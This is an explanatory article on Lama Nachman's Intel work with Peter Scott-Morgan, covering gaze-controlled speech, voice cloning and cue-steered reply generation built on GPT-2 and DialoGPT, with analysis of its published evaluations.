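# Lama Nachman and Peter Scott-Morgan: AI-assisted speech and the user's control over it

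## Peter 2.0 and how Nachman came to work on it

Lama Nachman, who directed a research laboratory at the chipmaker Intel, worked with Peter Scott-Morgan from about 2019 until June 2022 on a computer system that he could use to speak. Scott-Morgan was a British roboticist with motor neurone disease. Nachman's team gave him a keyboard that he operated with his eyes, and researched software that would listen to a conversation and suggest whole replies. Replying faster this way meant letting the software choose some of his words. Nachman told the podcast Pondering AI that most people give up a little control when the result is close enough, but she thought the loss of agency was far more serious for people with disabilities.

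### Motor neurone disease and Hawking's computer

Motor neurone disease (MND) damages the nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord that control muscles. The muscles weaken, stiffen and waste, which affects walking, talking, eating and breathing, according to LifeArc's *MND Insights Report* (2025). The most common form is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a name that Americans often use for the whole disease. There is no cure, and most people with ALS die of respiratory failure within three to five years of the first symptoms, according to Input magazine's 2021 profile of Scott-Morgan, *After ALS struck, he became the world’s most advanced cyborg*. LifeArc notes that some people with MND also experience changes in thinking and behaviour. Press accounts of Scott-Morgan often say that the disease spares the mind, as it seems to have done in his case.

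Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers any method or device that supplements or replaces natural speech, such as a letter board or a computer with a synthetic voice. With a computer, the main difficulty is entering the words. People who can speak can control a computer by voice, and people who can type can do almost anything with it, but someone who can do neither has no obvious way to use it.

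Nachman's team began working in 2011 with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lived with ALS for decades. The team first hoped to find a product already on the market. Nachman recalled in a ZDNet interview, *Human meets AI* (2020), that they tried several ideas with him, including gaze tracking, and nothing worked. By then his communication rate had fallen to about one word a minute, according to Scientific American's *Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World*.

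Hawking could still control only one muscle well, in his cheek. An infrared sensor on his glasses picked up each twitch, and the computer treated it as a press of a single button. Nachman described the rest of the design to the podcast host John Koetsier, in *Communication for all*. The software moved a highlight across a set of options, and Hawking twitched when it reached the one he wanted. He did everything on the machine this way, so the length of each list mattered a great deal. The team split long lists into levels and showed only the options relevant to the task.

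The mouse was the worst part of Hawking's old system. To click on one point, he had to wait while the computer scanned the screen in one direction and then the other, and opening a file took him about four minutes. The team replaced these sequences with direct commands, so he could open a file by starting to write its name. Scientific American reported that some tasks that had needed as many as 15 steps now needed five or fewer, and Intel said common tasks were ten times faster.

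The system also relied heavily on word prediction, which guesses the current word or the next one so that the user enters fewer letters. Intel replaced Hawking's simple old predictor with software that learned from his own writing, made by the London firm SwiftKey. The team also trained separate language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word) for conversation and for books.

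It is not clear exactly how much typing this saved Hawking, because Nachman gave different figures. At the launch she told Scientific American that he needed to type 20% of characters. She later told Koetsier that the share of letters he had to enter had fallen from more than 25% to less than 8%. The lower figure may come from a test she described to Koetsier, in which she ran text from Hawking's book through both predictors. A predictor that had learned from his writing would do well on that text.

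Intel named the software the Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT). Hawking wanted to control every letter and refused a new interface, so the team made many of the improvements in the software beneath the old one. He also insisted that other people be able to use the result, so the team kept the trigger separate from everything else. A person who could move only a finger could wear a motion-sensing ring, and Nachman estimated that a programmer could connect a new kind of movement in about a day. Intel released the full source code in August 2015 (Physics Today, *Intel releases software behind Stephen Hawking’s talking computer*, 2015), and the team kept improving Hawking's own system until he died in 2018.

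### Scott-Morgan's plan

Scott-Morgan had a degree in computing science, a postgraduate diploma in AI and a doctorate from Imperial College London, the first granted by a British robotics faculty. His book *The Robotics Revolution* came out in 1984. He later advised companies and governments on what he called their unwritten rules, the informal incentives that shape how an organisation behaves, according to *Dr Peter Scott-Morgan*, a biography from his literary agency, United Agents. In November 2016 he got out of a bath, tried to shake the water off his foot and found he could not move it. The diagnosis came in 2017, and doctors gave him about two years to live.

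Scott-Morgan believed he had a 50% chance of dying within two years and a 90% chance of dying within five. In *‘I refuse to merely stay alive’* (2021), an extract from his memoir, he wrote that most sufferers end up "almost totally locked in, able only to move their eyes". He responded by calling paralysis an engineering problem. Peter 2.0 was his name for the person he would become with the help of surgery, machines and AI. He also liked the word cyborg, by which he meant someone part human and part machine.

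At the end of 2020, the journalist Allie Nawrat set out the plan's seven parts in *Defeating motor neuron disease*. Two were operations. On 10 July 2018 surgeons fitted Scott-Morgan with a feeding tube, a catheter and a colostomy in one session, before he strictly needed them. On 10 October 2019 he had a laryngectomy, the removal of the voice box, to stop saliva from reaching his lungs and causing pneumonia. (Nawrat places the laryngectomy in the winter of 2018, but Input and Intel both date it to late 2019.) It prolonged his life but permanently ended his natural speech, so he urgently needed a working AAC system. He later described a night when he had an excruciating cramp in his foot and could not tell anyone.

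The other five parts were technical, and the companies that took them on donated their time and resources:

- CereProc, a speech technology firm in Edinburgh, made a synthetic copy of his voice.
- Embody Digital, in California, made an animated avatar of his face.
- Intel worked on how he would choose his words, using an eye tracker from the firm Tobii.
- DXC Technology, an IT services company, worked on a self-driving wheelchair and on joining all the parts together.
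- DXC and the wheelchair maker Permobil worked on an exoskeleton, in practice a wheelchair that would help him to stand up or lie down.

Lenovo supplied computing hardware. DXC also wanted to bring everything into a single interface, which Scott-Morgan would see through Microsoft's HoloLens headset. When Nawrat wrote, the voice, the avatar and the self-driving vehicle worked inside that interface, but Intel's gaze control and word prediction did not.

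The self-driving chair and the exoskeleton were no longer part of the plan by the time of the laryngectomy, according to The Next Web's *How Intel helped give the ‘world’s first’ cyborg a voice* (2020). Yet a few months after that article, DXC's Jerry Overton told Nawrat that he expected both in 2021, and during 2021 DXC was still describing the chair as a realistic medium-term goal. They were probably postponed rather than cancelled, but Scott-Morgan seems never to have received either. An obituary, *The man who would be machine* (2022), lists his equipment as an eye-tracking program and a heavily modified wheelchair that could raise him to a standing position.

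### How the two met

Accounts of the first contact differ. According to The Next Web, Nachman was in the audience when Scott-Morgan spoke at a London conference in early 2019. Nachman told ZDNet that the companies assisting him had contacted her because of her work with Hawking and her laboratory's research on people and AI. Nawrat writes that Scott-Morgan contacted Intel. These could all be steps in one sequence, and only the ZDNet version is in Nachman's own words. Nachman met him before the laryngectomy and was glad she had, because she saw how quick and funny he was and wanted the technology to preserve that.

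Nachman did not at first intend to use ACAT. Intel had written it for people whom existing products could not serve, and Scott-Morgan could move his eyes well enough to use commercial gaze systems. Those systems would let him talk, but they were closed to outside developers, and his plan depended on combining a voice from one company, an avatar from another and a wheelchair from a third. ACAT was open and modular, so Nachman's team took what she called a detour and added gaze control to it so that he could speak when he left hospital. Research on suggested replies continued at the same time. That research had drawn her to the project because Scott-Morgan, unlike Hawking, was willing to trade some control for speed.

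### The documentary and its reception

Scott-Morgan became well known in Britain through *Peter: The Human Cyborg*, an hour-long documentary that Channel 4 broadcast on 26 August 2020. Chris Durlacher directed it for Cardiff Productions. Channel 4's commissioning announcement, *Peter The Human Guinea Pig*, said that filming would last 18 months and that Scott-Morgan aimed to become the world's first human cyborg. Wellcome's *Bionic Man* records a 2019 grant from the research charity to follow him for two years on television and in audio. Australian viewers saw the film in May 2021, as TV Blackbox's *Peter* (2021) announced.

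The film covered the surgery, the wheelchair, the copying of his voice and the progress of the disease, so the communication system was only one of its subjects. Critics paid the system little attention. *It is a rare compliment these days to complain of a documentary*, a round-up in the trade magazine Broadcast, quotes five national newspapers, and none of the quoted passages mentions how he spoke. The critics praised his courage, and the Telegraph's wished the film were longer. Lucy Mangan of the Guardian observed that the disease was moving too fast for the more extreme interventions he had hoped for. Christopher Stevens of the Daily Mail wanted to wait and see how well the inventions worked.

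Church Times' *TV review* (2020) did take up the question of whose words these were. It described Scott-Morgan as using AI to generate what he would be likely to say. That seemed to the reviewer to cross "a significant ethical boundary", although in action it did not appear to threaten his integrity as a person. The concern was fair, but the reassurance rested on a mistake, because the reviewer cannot have watched him use the reply software. In August 2020, the month of the broadcast, Nachman told ZDNet that her team had not yet deployed it with him.

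The cyborg label also drew objections. Rupert Hawksley of the i complained that Channel 4 had tried to sell the story as a science-fiction fantasy, when the film worked far better as a picture of the "mundane horror" of MND. The claim that Scott-Morgan was the first cyborg is weak. Live Science's *Who was the first cyborg?* gives the stronger case to Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor who in 2002 had electrodes in the nerves of his arm and used them to move a robot hand on another continent. It also mentions Neil Harbisson, an artist whom the British government allowed in 2004 to wear his colour-sensing antenna in a passport photograph. Scott-Morgan has a claim only if a cyborg must be half human and half machine, and Live Science described him as still becoming one.

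The reception among people with MND seems to have been warm, though the evidence is thin. The chief executive of the MND Association (2022) called Scott-Morgan a hero of hers, and Input reported that many ALS patients and their families saw him the same way. Both statements date from the days after his death, and he had joined the association's board of trustees in 2018. They are little evidence of what other patients thought of the film, or whether they would have wanted the same technology.

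Money is the more serious objection. Church Times remarked on his "enviable financial resources", and several large companies worked for him without charge. Few patients are in that position. The MND Association has estimated the average cost of living with the disease at £14,500 a year, and 87% of respondents to its survey were worried about paying for essentials. Scott-Morgan replied that the work was for everybody with MND, and he pushed for as much of it as possible to be open source, as ACAT already was. CereProc kept his voice out of the open-source release, but other people could have the company build voices of their own and connect them to the open parts.

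His memoir, *Peter 2.0*, came out in hardback on 1 April 2021, according to Foyles' listing, *Peter 2.0* (2021). That July he addressed a parliamentary group through his avatar to oppose an assisted dying bill (John Pring, *‘Human cyborg’ tells MPs*, 2021). He argued that his own life disproved the assumption that nobody could thrive with late-stage MND. The speech was a recording, which suits someone who writes with his eyes because listeners don't have to wait for the next sentence. They did have to wait in live conversation, since he was still composing letter by letter and word by word in 2021, according to Input.

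### Timeline

- **2011:** Nachman's team begins work with Hawking.
- **August 2015:** Intel releases ACAT as open-source software.
- **2017:** Scott-Morgan receives his diagnosis.
- **July 2018:** He has the first of his planned operations.
- **Early 2019:** Nachman hears him speak in London, in The Next Web's account.
- **October 2019:** The laryngectomy ends his natural speech.
- **August 2020:** Channel 4 broadcasts *Peter: The Human Cyborg*.
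- **2020:** He launches the Scott-Morgan Foundation, a charity for technology that helps people with extreme disability.
- **April 2021:** *Peter 2.0* appears.
- **15 June 2022:** Scott-Morgan dies, aged 64.

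## The gaze-controlled system he spoke with

### Before the operation

Nachman's team added gaze control to ACAT because the commercial gaze systems were closed to the other parts of Scott-Morgan's plan. She was reluctant at first because he could already write and control a computer with his eyes, so a new gaze keyboard seemed to her a waste of Intel's resources, according to The Next Web.

The gaze-controlled system had to be ready when Scott-Morgan left hospital, because surgeons were going to remove his voice box in October 2019. If Nachman first heard him in early 2019, her team had nine months at most. Hawking had waited about two years for a system he could use, but Intel could now build on that software. The team still had to redesign the screen, because selecting a key by looking directly at it requires a different layout from waiting for a highlight to reach it.

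The Next Web reported that Scott-Morgan stayed mute after the operation until the system arrived "soon" afterwards. But the same article describes him as already able to write with his eyes, so perhaps mute here means that he could not yet speak in his own voice.

### From a glance to a spoken sentence

Suppose a friend asks Scott-Morgan whether he wants to go out, and he wants to answer "Only if it stops raining". ACAT shows a keyboard on his screen, and a Tobii eye tracker works out where on the screen he is looking. To type the O, he looks at it and holds his gaze for a moment. Gaze keyboards usually need this pause because people also use their eyes to read the screen, and without the pause, every glance at a key would select that key.

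The O appears, and the word predictor offers a few words that begin with it. If "only" is among them, he looks at it and avoids typing the other three letters. The predictor then offers likely next words, and he continues until the sentence is complete. When he tells the system to speak, CereProc's software turns the text into speech in a copy of his voice, and the avatar's face moves in time with it.

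Hawking had only one button, so he chose by scanning: he pressed the button when a moving highlight reached the option he wanted. According to Intel's *Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT) User Guide*, this takes at least two presses in later versions of ACAT. The first picks a block of the screen, such as the predicted words, and the second picks an item in that block.

The user spends most of that time waiting. If the highlight moved once a second, the fourth item in the third block would take about seven seconds to reach. With gaze control, Scott-Morgan could look straight at it. But scanning works with any one reliable movement, while a gaze keyboard requires accurate control of the eyes. Nachman told ZDNet that people without such control might still look left or right, and ACAT could treat that movement as the button press.

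### The voice and the avatar

Scott-Morgan began looking for a voice well before he lost his own. Most of what he found was made for call centres, according to Nawrat, in *How an MND sufferer became the world’s first human cyborg*. In mid-2018 he came across CereProc, which had rebuilt the voice of the American film critic Roger Ebert after cancer surgery. Matthew Aylett, the company's chief scientific officer, led the work. (The transcript of Nachman's interview with Koetsier credits the voice to a "Sarah Prock", which is a mishearing of CereProc.)

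Scott-Morgan recorded more than 1,000 phrases in over 15 hours of sessions. CereProc used them to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to produce speech from text. Older systems instead joined pieces of recorded sound. Aylett told Nawrat that the first neural version was smooth but did not sound like Scott-Morgan, and that the likeness came as the technology improved. Aylett had a copy of the voice ready three months before the operation, and he played Scott-Morgan a demonstration of it singing "Pure Imagination" from the 1971 film *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory*.

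Few patients could manage 15 hours of recording, especially once their speech has begun to fail. CereProc's *Voice Demo* gives four hours as the requirement for its neural system, compared with 30 for typical systems. The amount needed has since fallen much further. In a conversation published by the MND Association (2026), a woman named Tracy, who speaks through an eye-gaze device, says she wants her own voice because she doesn't want to "sound like a robot or lose my individuality". Iain, who looks after her, says a good copy needs about half an hour of recordings. They had found only about a minute, and the resulting voice made her sound posh.

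Scott-Morgan also wanted to keep his range of tone. CereProc gave him four voice styles: intimate, enthusiastic, neutral and conversational. Nachman recalled that he had recorded perhaps ten versions of the word "really". A person can say it to show interest, surprise or disbelief, but it is written the same way each time.

People who can speak choose a tone without thinking, but Scott-Morgan would have had to choose it with his eyes, which takes time and could spoil a joke. Aylett wanted the interface to use all the "knobs and dials" on the voice. When Nachman spoke to Koetsier, her team was still thinking about how to offer such choices quickly. It is not clear how many of them Scott-Morgan could ever reach during a conversation.

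The avatar addressed a similar loss, since MND would eventually stop Scott-Morgan's face from moving. Embody Digital, the startup of University of Southern California computer scientist Ari Shapiro, made him an animated three-dimensional head that would appear to speak his words and show emotion. *Everywhere at Once* (Altman, 2019) describes the company's apps, which let people create avatars that looked and spoke like them. Scott-Morgan wore his avatar on a screen on his chest and hoped one day to have it projected onto his face, according to Grunge's *The Untold Truth Of The World's First Human Cyborg*, which cites Input.

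### The silence gap

Nachman used the term "silence gap" for the pause between the end of another person's remark and the user's spoken reply. A good voice does not shorten this pause, which is usually well under a second in ordinary conversation. She told ZDNet that even with very fast gaze control, at "400 milliseconds or so", there was still quite a gap.

The fewer selections a user has to make, the faster they can reply. As an idealised example, suppose a reply has 60 characters, or ten to twelve words, and each selection takes 0.4 seconds. Typing every character takes 60 selections, or 24 seconds. If word prediction cuts the number of selections to 15, the reply takes 6 seconds. If the software offers the whole reply and the user selects it, the reply takes 0.4 seconds.

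The figure of 15 selections is a reasonable assumption. Nachman told Nawrat that Scott-Morgan needed to type only around 10% of the letters. For this reply, he would type about six letters and select a predicted word about ten times.

These times leave out searching and reading, which matter most for the methods that look fastest. An experienced user hardly needs to search for letters. Predicted words change after every selection, so the user must keep checking the list. A whole reply takes even longer to check because the user must read it before deciding whether to say it. The last column below adds half a second for each check of the word list and assumes that the user reads five suggested replies in full at 240 words a minute.

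| Method | Selections | Selecting only | With checking and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter by letter | 60 | 24 seconds | about 24 seconds |
| Word prediction | 15 | 6 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Whole reply | 1 | 0.4 seconds | about 15 seconds |

On these assumptions, whole replies lose their advantage over word prediction. They would regain it if the user could skim, or if the first suggestion were usually right. If none of the five were right, the user would have spent 15 seconds and would still have to type the answer. Word prediction also becomes slower than typing every letter once each check takes more than 1.2 seconds.

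Nachman had already run into this problem with Hawking. Hawking at first rejected a better word predictor because he knew where to look for each word in the old one. The new predictor offered the word sooner, but he missed it because he wasn't looking where it appeared.

Real gaze typing can be much slower than any of these figures. Google's *SpeakFaster Observer* project recorded one AAC user's everyday typing from November 2021 to April 2022, including more than 130 hours of key presses made by gaze. The average speed was 8.1 words a minute, whereas typing a letter every 400 milliseconds would give about 30. At the measured speed, the 60-character reply takes about a minute and a half. The user also made about 18% more key presses than there were characters in the finished text, so on average prediction and other shortcuts did not produce a net saving in key presses. Corrections may explain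 part of that. The results varied widely and came from one person using a different system, but they are a good reason not to treat 400 milliseconds as a typical pace.

### What is known about his own speed

Scott-Morgan used the system in daily life. Nachman told Koetsier that it was how he communicated after the surgery, and she spoke to him every week. He also helped to write a conference paper about it, *Peter 2.0: Building a Cyborg* (Aylett, Shapiro, Prasad and colleagues, 2022), with Nachman and four others. The paper was due to be presented at a conference in Corfu that opened two weeks after he died. Its abstract describes the aim as preserving his character through the voice and the avatar.

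His speed is much harder to establish. The 10% figure is the only number Nachman gave Nawrat about Scott-Morgan's typing, and it leaves out the time he spent finding and choosing words. Nawrat calls the gaze control speed impressive but does not give it in words per minute. The interviews contain no comparison between ACAT and the commercial gaze keyboard he could have used instead. ACAT clearly gave him a way to connect his voice and avatar, but there is no good evidence that he could talk faster with it than with an existing product.

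The connections were also incomplete in March 2021, when DXC's headset interface still lacked Intel's features. Nachman wanted ACAT and that interface to look alike, or to merge, so that Scott-Morgan would not have to learn a second set of eye movements.

### ACAT after Scott-Morgan

Intel has continued to develop ACAT, but the public version no longer seems to include gaze control. Nachman told Nawrat in 2021 that Intel would keep the new capabilities open source, and Intel's *Assistive Computing* demonstration included gaze tracking among its latest modules. Yet the feature table in Intel's *Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT)*, which covers versions 1.5 to 3, does not list it. Intel's current project page lists keyboards, cameras, switches and brain signals as inputs. The user guide describes the camera option as detecting a raised eyebrow or a moving cheek, so it is not a substitute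 for gaze control. Anyone who wanted to copy Scott-Morgan's arrangement would probably have to add gaze control again.

Intel released ACAT 2.0 in December 2023, with a new interface and better prediction of words and sentences. The same feature table shows that versions 2 and 3 lack the mouse control and the menus for other Windows programs that version 1.5 had. These versions are mainly tools for speaking, while Hawking used ACAT to run his whole computer.

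Version 3.0 followed in March 2024 and added input from brain signals, according to Intel's *Releases*. It was for people who cannot move any muscle and so cannot use a switch or a gaze tracker. The user wears a cap of electrodes that detect the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). Nachman wanted equipment that cost a few hundred dollars rather than the $20,000 or so of a high-fidelity system. A cheap cap has fewer electrodes, so the team used signal processing and machine learning to make up for the weaker data. Older systems were slow because they had to repeat each measurement many times to identify the user's choice reliably. In August 2020 Nachman hoped to release the software by the end of that year, so it arrived more than three years late.

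The latest full release is 3.13, a security fix from May 2025. In April 2026 Intel posted a developer preview of version 4.0. Its notes in Intel's *Releases* (2025) are dated 31 December 2025. The preview supports only one headset, the Unicorn Hybrid Black, a ready-made wireless model that has eight channels and needs no custom hardware. A new compact window lets people use other programs while they communicate.

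There is very little evidence of how well the brain-signal version works for patients. In *ACAT Tool Kit & OpenBCI EEG Gel Cap*, a post on the website of the electrode maker OpenBCI, a hobbyist in Morocco described using it at home to write a name and hold a conversation. This shows that the parts can work together outside Intel's laboratory, but the post does not mention any disability or give a speed or an error rate.

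Accuracy with other EEG systems averaged around 70% for people with ALS, according to *SSVEP BCI and Eye Tracking Use by Individuals With Late-Stage ALS*. At that rate, about 18 of the 60 selections in the earlier example would be wrong. If the user corrected every mistake with the same 70% accuracy, the reply would take about 150 selections on average. Poor eyesight lowers accuracy further, because the user still has to see the options on the screen. In one study of 25 people with ALS, the eight who scored below 70% all had visual impairments.

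Implanted electrodes now do far better. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has ALS, uses an implant at home that decodes his brain activity when he tries to speak or move. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that his speech through it was 99% accurate over two years of daily use without researchers present. The implant lets Harrell produce his own words without typing them letter by letter. But it requires brain surgery, and Nachman chose a cap because she wanted something many more people could use.

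## Software that suggests whole replies

### The intended loop

With gaze control, Scott-Morgan still had to build every sentence from letters and predicted words. Nachman researched suggested replies as a way to remove most of that work. In the design she described to ZDNet in August 2020, software would listen to the conversation and show several complete replies. If one was good enough, he would select it by looking at it. If not, he would enter a keyword or theme as a cue, and the software would write new replies based on it. If those failed too, he would type the reply himself.

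Suppose again that a friend asks whether he wants to go out, and he wants to answer "Only if it stops raining". The software might offer "Yes, I'd love to" and "No, I'm a bit tired". He types "rain" as a cue and gets "Not while it's raining". That takes six selections: four letters, one to send the cue and one to pick the reply. Word prediction might need about as many for a sentence this short, so the cue saves selections mainly on longer replies. The new reply is also not quite what he meant, so he must edit it or use it as it is.

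Nachman told Koetsier that the first suggestions would be wrong most of the time. She wanted an option between accepting a suggestion and going back to typing letter by letter, which is why much of the research went into the cue.

### Four problems with GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gave the team a starting point they had not had with Hawking in 2011. But Nachman described four problems in turning it into a conversation aid.

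GPT-2 had learned from web pages, so it could continue a text fluently, but it had not been trained on dialogue, where a reply has to answer what somebody else has just said. The remedy was to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case conversations.

GPT-2 also gave the user no way to steer what it wrote. It continues the text so far, so the team had to train it with an extra input from the user and decide whether that input should be a theme, an intent or a keyword.

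Another problem was matching Scott-Morgan's own style. He had written very little compared with the millions of pages used to train GPT-2, so training the model on his text might barely change its output. Nachman was considering whether to fine-tune the model on his text anyway, or to leave it unchanged and use his text to adjust its choice of words as it wrote.

The last problem was that GPT-2 was best at suggesting things most people would say. Someone who wants to disagree can't use five versions of "That sounds great", so the suggestions had to differ from one another as well as fit the conversation. But a model that moves away from its most likely sentences will probably also produce more odd ones. Nachman told ZDNet that the software still occasionally gave "really strange answers", and she saw reliability as the main obstacle to releasing it.

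Nachman had not settled how Scott-Morgan could signal that he wanted sarcasm. A cue indicates what a reply should be about, but sarcastic people often say the opposite of what they think. If a friend complains about a week of rain and he enters "lovely", the software cannot determine whether he is joking. Nachman considered a sarcasm mode that he could switch on. She also considered having the software predict the mood from what he had entered, so that he could tag it more easily. Either control would take him time to use, as choosing a voice style does, and would also take up space on the screen. None of her team's later papers on the reply software includes such a control.

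### The 2021 model

*Controllable Response Generation for Assistive Use-cases* (Kumar, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes the model that came out of this research. Nachman and her four co-authors concentrated on steering the replies and left personal style for later.

They started from the medium-sized version of DialoGPT, a relative of GPT-2 trained on millions of Reddit conversations. This version has 345 million parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. They fine-tuned it on DailyDialog, a collection of 13,118 everyday conversations on subjects such as tourism, culture and education. The model received up to five previous turns of a conversation and learned to produce the next one.

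To learn to follow cues, the model also needed examples of a cue paired with a reply. DailyDialog contains no cues, so the team extracted them from the real replies. A program called KeyBERT compared each word with the whole reply and picked the words closest to it in meaning, so nobody had to label cues by hand. In one conversation about using a printer, the real reply is "Now press this button" and the cue is "button". The model received the conversation and the cue, with markers to tell them apart, and learned to produce the reply.

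A user could type a cue, but picking one is quicker, so the team built two programs to suggest them. The extractive predictor uses DialoGPT to write several possible replies and extracts keywords from them. The generative predictor is a copy of GPT-2 that the team fine-tuned to predict likely cues directly from the conversation. The generative predictor did slightly better. Its cues were less alike (an average similarity of 0.227, against 0.265), and an automatic scorer rated the replies written from them as a little more coherent and human-like.

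The team also changed what the model learned to aim for. Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures its errors, and Kumar and colleagues added up three losses:

L = αL_m + βL_n + γL_k

L_m is the usual language-model loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the words of the real reply. L_n is high when the model fails to pick the real reply out of two candidates. L_k is the new term, and it is high when the model is unlikely to use the cue anywhere. The weights α and β were both 1, and γ was 0.005. For a single cue:

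L_k = the minimum, over all positions i in the reply, of −log p_i(cue)

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Suppose a reply has three positions, and the cue has probabilities of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.05 at them. The negative logarithms are 4.61, 1.20 and 3.00, and L_k is the smallest of these, 1.20. The cue therefore needs a high probability at only one position, and repeating it does not lower L_k. After weighting by γ, the term adds only 0.006 to the total loss.

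One variant of L_k also rewarded words close in meaning to the cue. Another handled several cues by adding their losses.

### What the cues achieved

The team tested the models on 6,740 pairs, each containing a conversation and its real next reply. The table below includes perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for another language model to predict. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable.

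| Measure | No cue | Cue as input | Cue as input, plus L_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cue: how often it appears in the reply | 8.3% | 67.2% | 69.4% |
| One cue: similarity to the real reply | 0.271 | 0.539 | 0.542 |
| One cue: perplexity | 39.1 | 41.8 | 43.1 |
| Several cues: how often they appear | 4.1% | 29.3% | 30.0% |
| Several cues: perplexity | 39.1 | 75.3 | 84.0 |

Giving the model the cue raised cue insertion by 58.9 percentage points, and the added loss raised it by only another 2.2. The small effect of the added loss is not surprising, because the cue came from the real reply and the ordinary loss L_m already penalised the model for giving that word a low probability at its proper place. Weighting the added loss more heavily (γ = 1) made the model use the cue 74.6% of the time, but perplexity rose to about 90 and the replies became much less varied.

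The added loss also made little difference to human ratings. *CueBot* (Kumar, Su and colleagues, 2022) gives detailed ratings for 100 conversations, each judged by three people. The raters found the two cue-trained models' replies equally relevant to the cue 77% of the time. They preferred the model with the added loss in 14% of cases and the one without it in 9%.

The similarity scores were bound to rise, because the model received a word from the real reply and the team then measured how close its output came to that same reply. The test is still a reasonable imitation of a user who knows what they want to say and types the most important word of it. It is much weaker evidence about a user who picks, from several suggested cues, the one nearest to what they want to say.

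A cue also determines only one word of the reply. In a job interview from the test data, the interviewer asks about experience in promotion, and the cue is "salesman". The model generated a fluent reply that contained the cue but falsely gave the speaker a sales job in a car dealership. In the real reply, he had worked for a company called P and G.

Perplexity is harder to interpret. It rose slightly with one cue, which may not be a fault, since a specific reply is less predictable than a bland one. With several cues, perplexity roughly doubled and the automatic score for fitting the conversation fell from 0.541 to about 0.49, so those replies probably did read worse.

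### The crowdworker test

Kumar and colleagues also had people try the whole procedure on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small tasks for pay. Each worker read a conversation and chose one of nine cues, which brought up two replies, one from the model and one written by another person. The worker could use either reply, edit one, or write a new one.

In 121 interactions, workers used the model's reply 34.7% of the time and the human one 29.7% of the time. The difference, about 42 choices against 36, could easily be chance. In the remaining third or so, they presumably wrote their own. When workers edited a reply, the edit rate (roughly, the share of words they changed) was 0.39 for the model's replies and 0.45 for the human ones. Changing about two words in five, as they did with the model's replies, would be a lot of work for someone typing with their eyes.

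The test supports the claim that the model's replies were about as acceptable as a stranger's, which is weaker than the team's conclusion that suggesting cues and then replies was the right strategy. The workers did not have ALS, and they were answering in other people's conversations, so they had no fixed thought to get across. They also seem to have chosen and edited replies with an ordinary keyboard. Most said that ease of editing was not why they picked a reply, but they had little reason to choose on that basis. Someone who types by gaze has a strong reason to do so, and the test could not measure that effect.

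### CueBot

Two papers in May 2022 described a system, built on the model, that a person could operate. *Cue-bot* (Kumar, Su and colleagues, 2022) described the interface for a demonstration at a computational linguistics conference, and *CueBot* appeared at a workshop on assistive technology. The models and their scores were unchanged from 2021.

The loop ran in a different order from the one Nachman had described in 2020. In the published example, someone asks "Hi Peter, what are you up to this Friday?" Google's speech recognition turns the question into text, and the screen shows the cues "movie", "family" and "home". Full replies appear only after the user picks one of these cues or enters another. He can edit the reply he chooses before pressing a button to speak it. Showing the cues first adds a selection every time, but a few single words are much quicker to read than several sentences.

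The user controlled all of this with a cheaper Tobii eye tracker sold to gamers and OptiKey, a free on-screen keyboard for people with MND. It did not yet run inside ACAT.

Kumar and colleagues reported that replying with a suggested cue took 10% of the keystrokes and 30% of the time needed to type the reply in full. When the user typed the cue, the reply took about 35% of the keystrokes and 60% of the time. Time fell less than keystrokes in both cases, presumably because people still had to read the options.

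The comparison was with typing every character, though, and Scott-Morgan already had word prediction. None of the three papers compares suggested replies with word prediction, which was the relevant comparison for him. The timings may also come from the crowdworkers, whom the team had asked to type their final replies on an on-screen keyboard, so gaze typing could give different results.

The workshop paper added a small study of gaze control. Kumar and colleagues asked seven people to use the system with their eyes alone, imitating a user with a disability. Each chose two of four tasks, such as asking for groceries or explaining that they had a headache and needed a doctor's appointment. A researcher played the other speaker without knowing which tasks they had chosen. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and participants spent the first half hour learning about the study and getting used to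 the eye tracker.

The users found the cues useful and said the replies were close to what they wanted to say. One was pleased that entering "spider" produced a suggestion to see *Spider-Man*, but also found some suggested cues irrelevant. These results are encouraging, but a test with seven volunteers doing set tasks for an hour cannot show how well the system would serve somebody who depended on it all day. The team said the pandemic and a shortage of hardware had slowed testing.

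*CueBot* also reports that sending speech to Google raised privacy concerns, since the microphone picks up whoever is talking to the user. The team wanted to move speech recognition onto the user's own computer. Both language models had learned from large amounts of uncontrolled text and could suggest something offensive or biased, which the team had not yet worked on preventing.

### Whether Scott-Morgan used it

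Scott-Morgan almost certainly never used the reply generator in daily life. Some press accounts from 2020 suggest that he did, partly because Intel announced the gaze keyboard and the research on replies together. But he did not yet have the generator in August 2020, when Nachman told ZDNet that she expected a first version to reach him in nine months to a year, between May and August 2021.

That date passed. In December 2021 Kumar and colleagues wrote that they still planned to deploy the system and were working with patients to collect feedback. In May 2022 both CueBot papers listed integration with ACAT and studies with ALS patients as next steps. The workshop took place on 27 May, and Scott-Morgan died on 15 June.

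The papers report no test with Scott-Morgan, and he could not rely on the system for conversation because it had not yet been studied with patients. He may well have tried a prototype, since he discussed the technical choices with Nachman in detail and the "Peter" in the published example is presumably him.

### The Scott-Morgan Foundation's system

GPT-2 and DialoGPT are now obsolete. A current language model can take a cue, some facts about the user and a request for sarcasm as written instructions, with no special training. This removes the need for much of what Nachman's team had to build, but the user still has to give those instructions, which takes time with gaze control.

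The charity that Scott-Morgan launched in 2020 has since produced its own reply-suggesting system, VoxAI. According to Computer Weekly, Bernard Muller, the charity's chief technologist, developed it in a five-year project. Press coverage appeared in December 2025, so the project probably began while Scott-Morgan was alive. Muller, who is paralysed by ALS, told Observer's *Built by and for People With Paralysis, This ALS Tech Gives A.I* (2025) that he built the system "letter by letter with my eyes".

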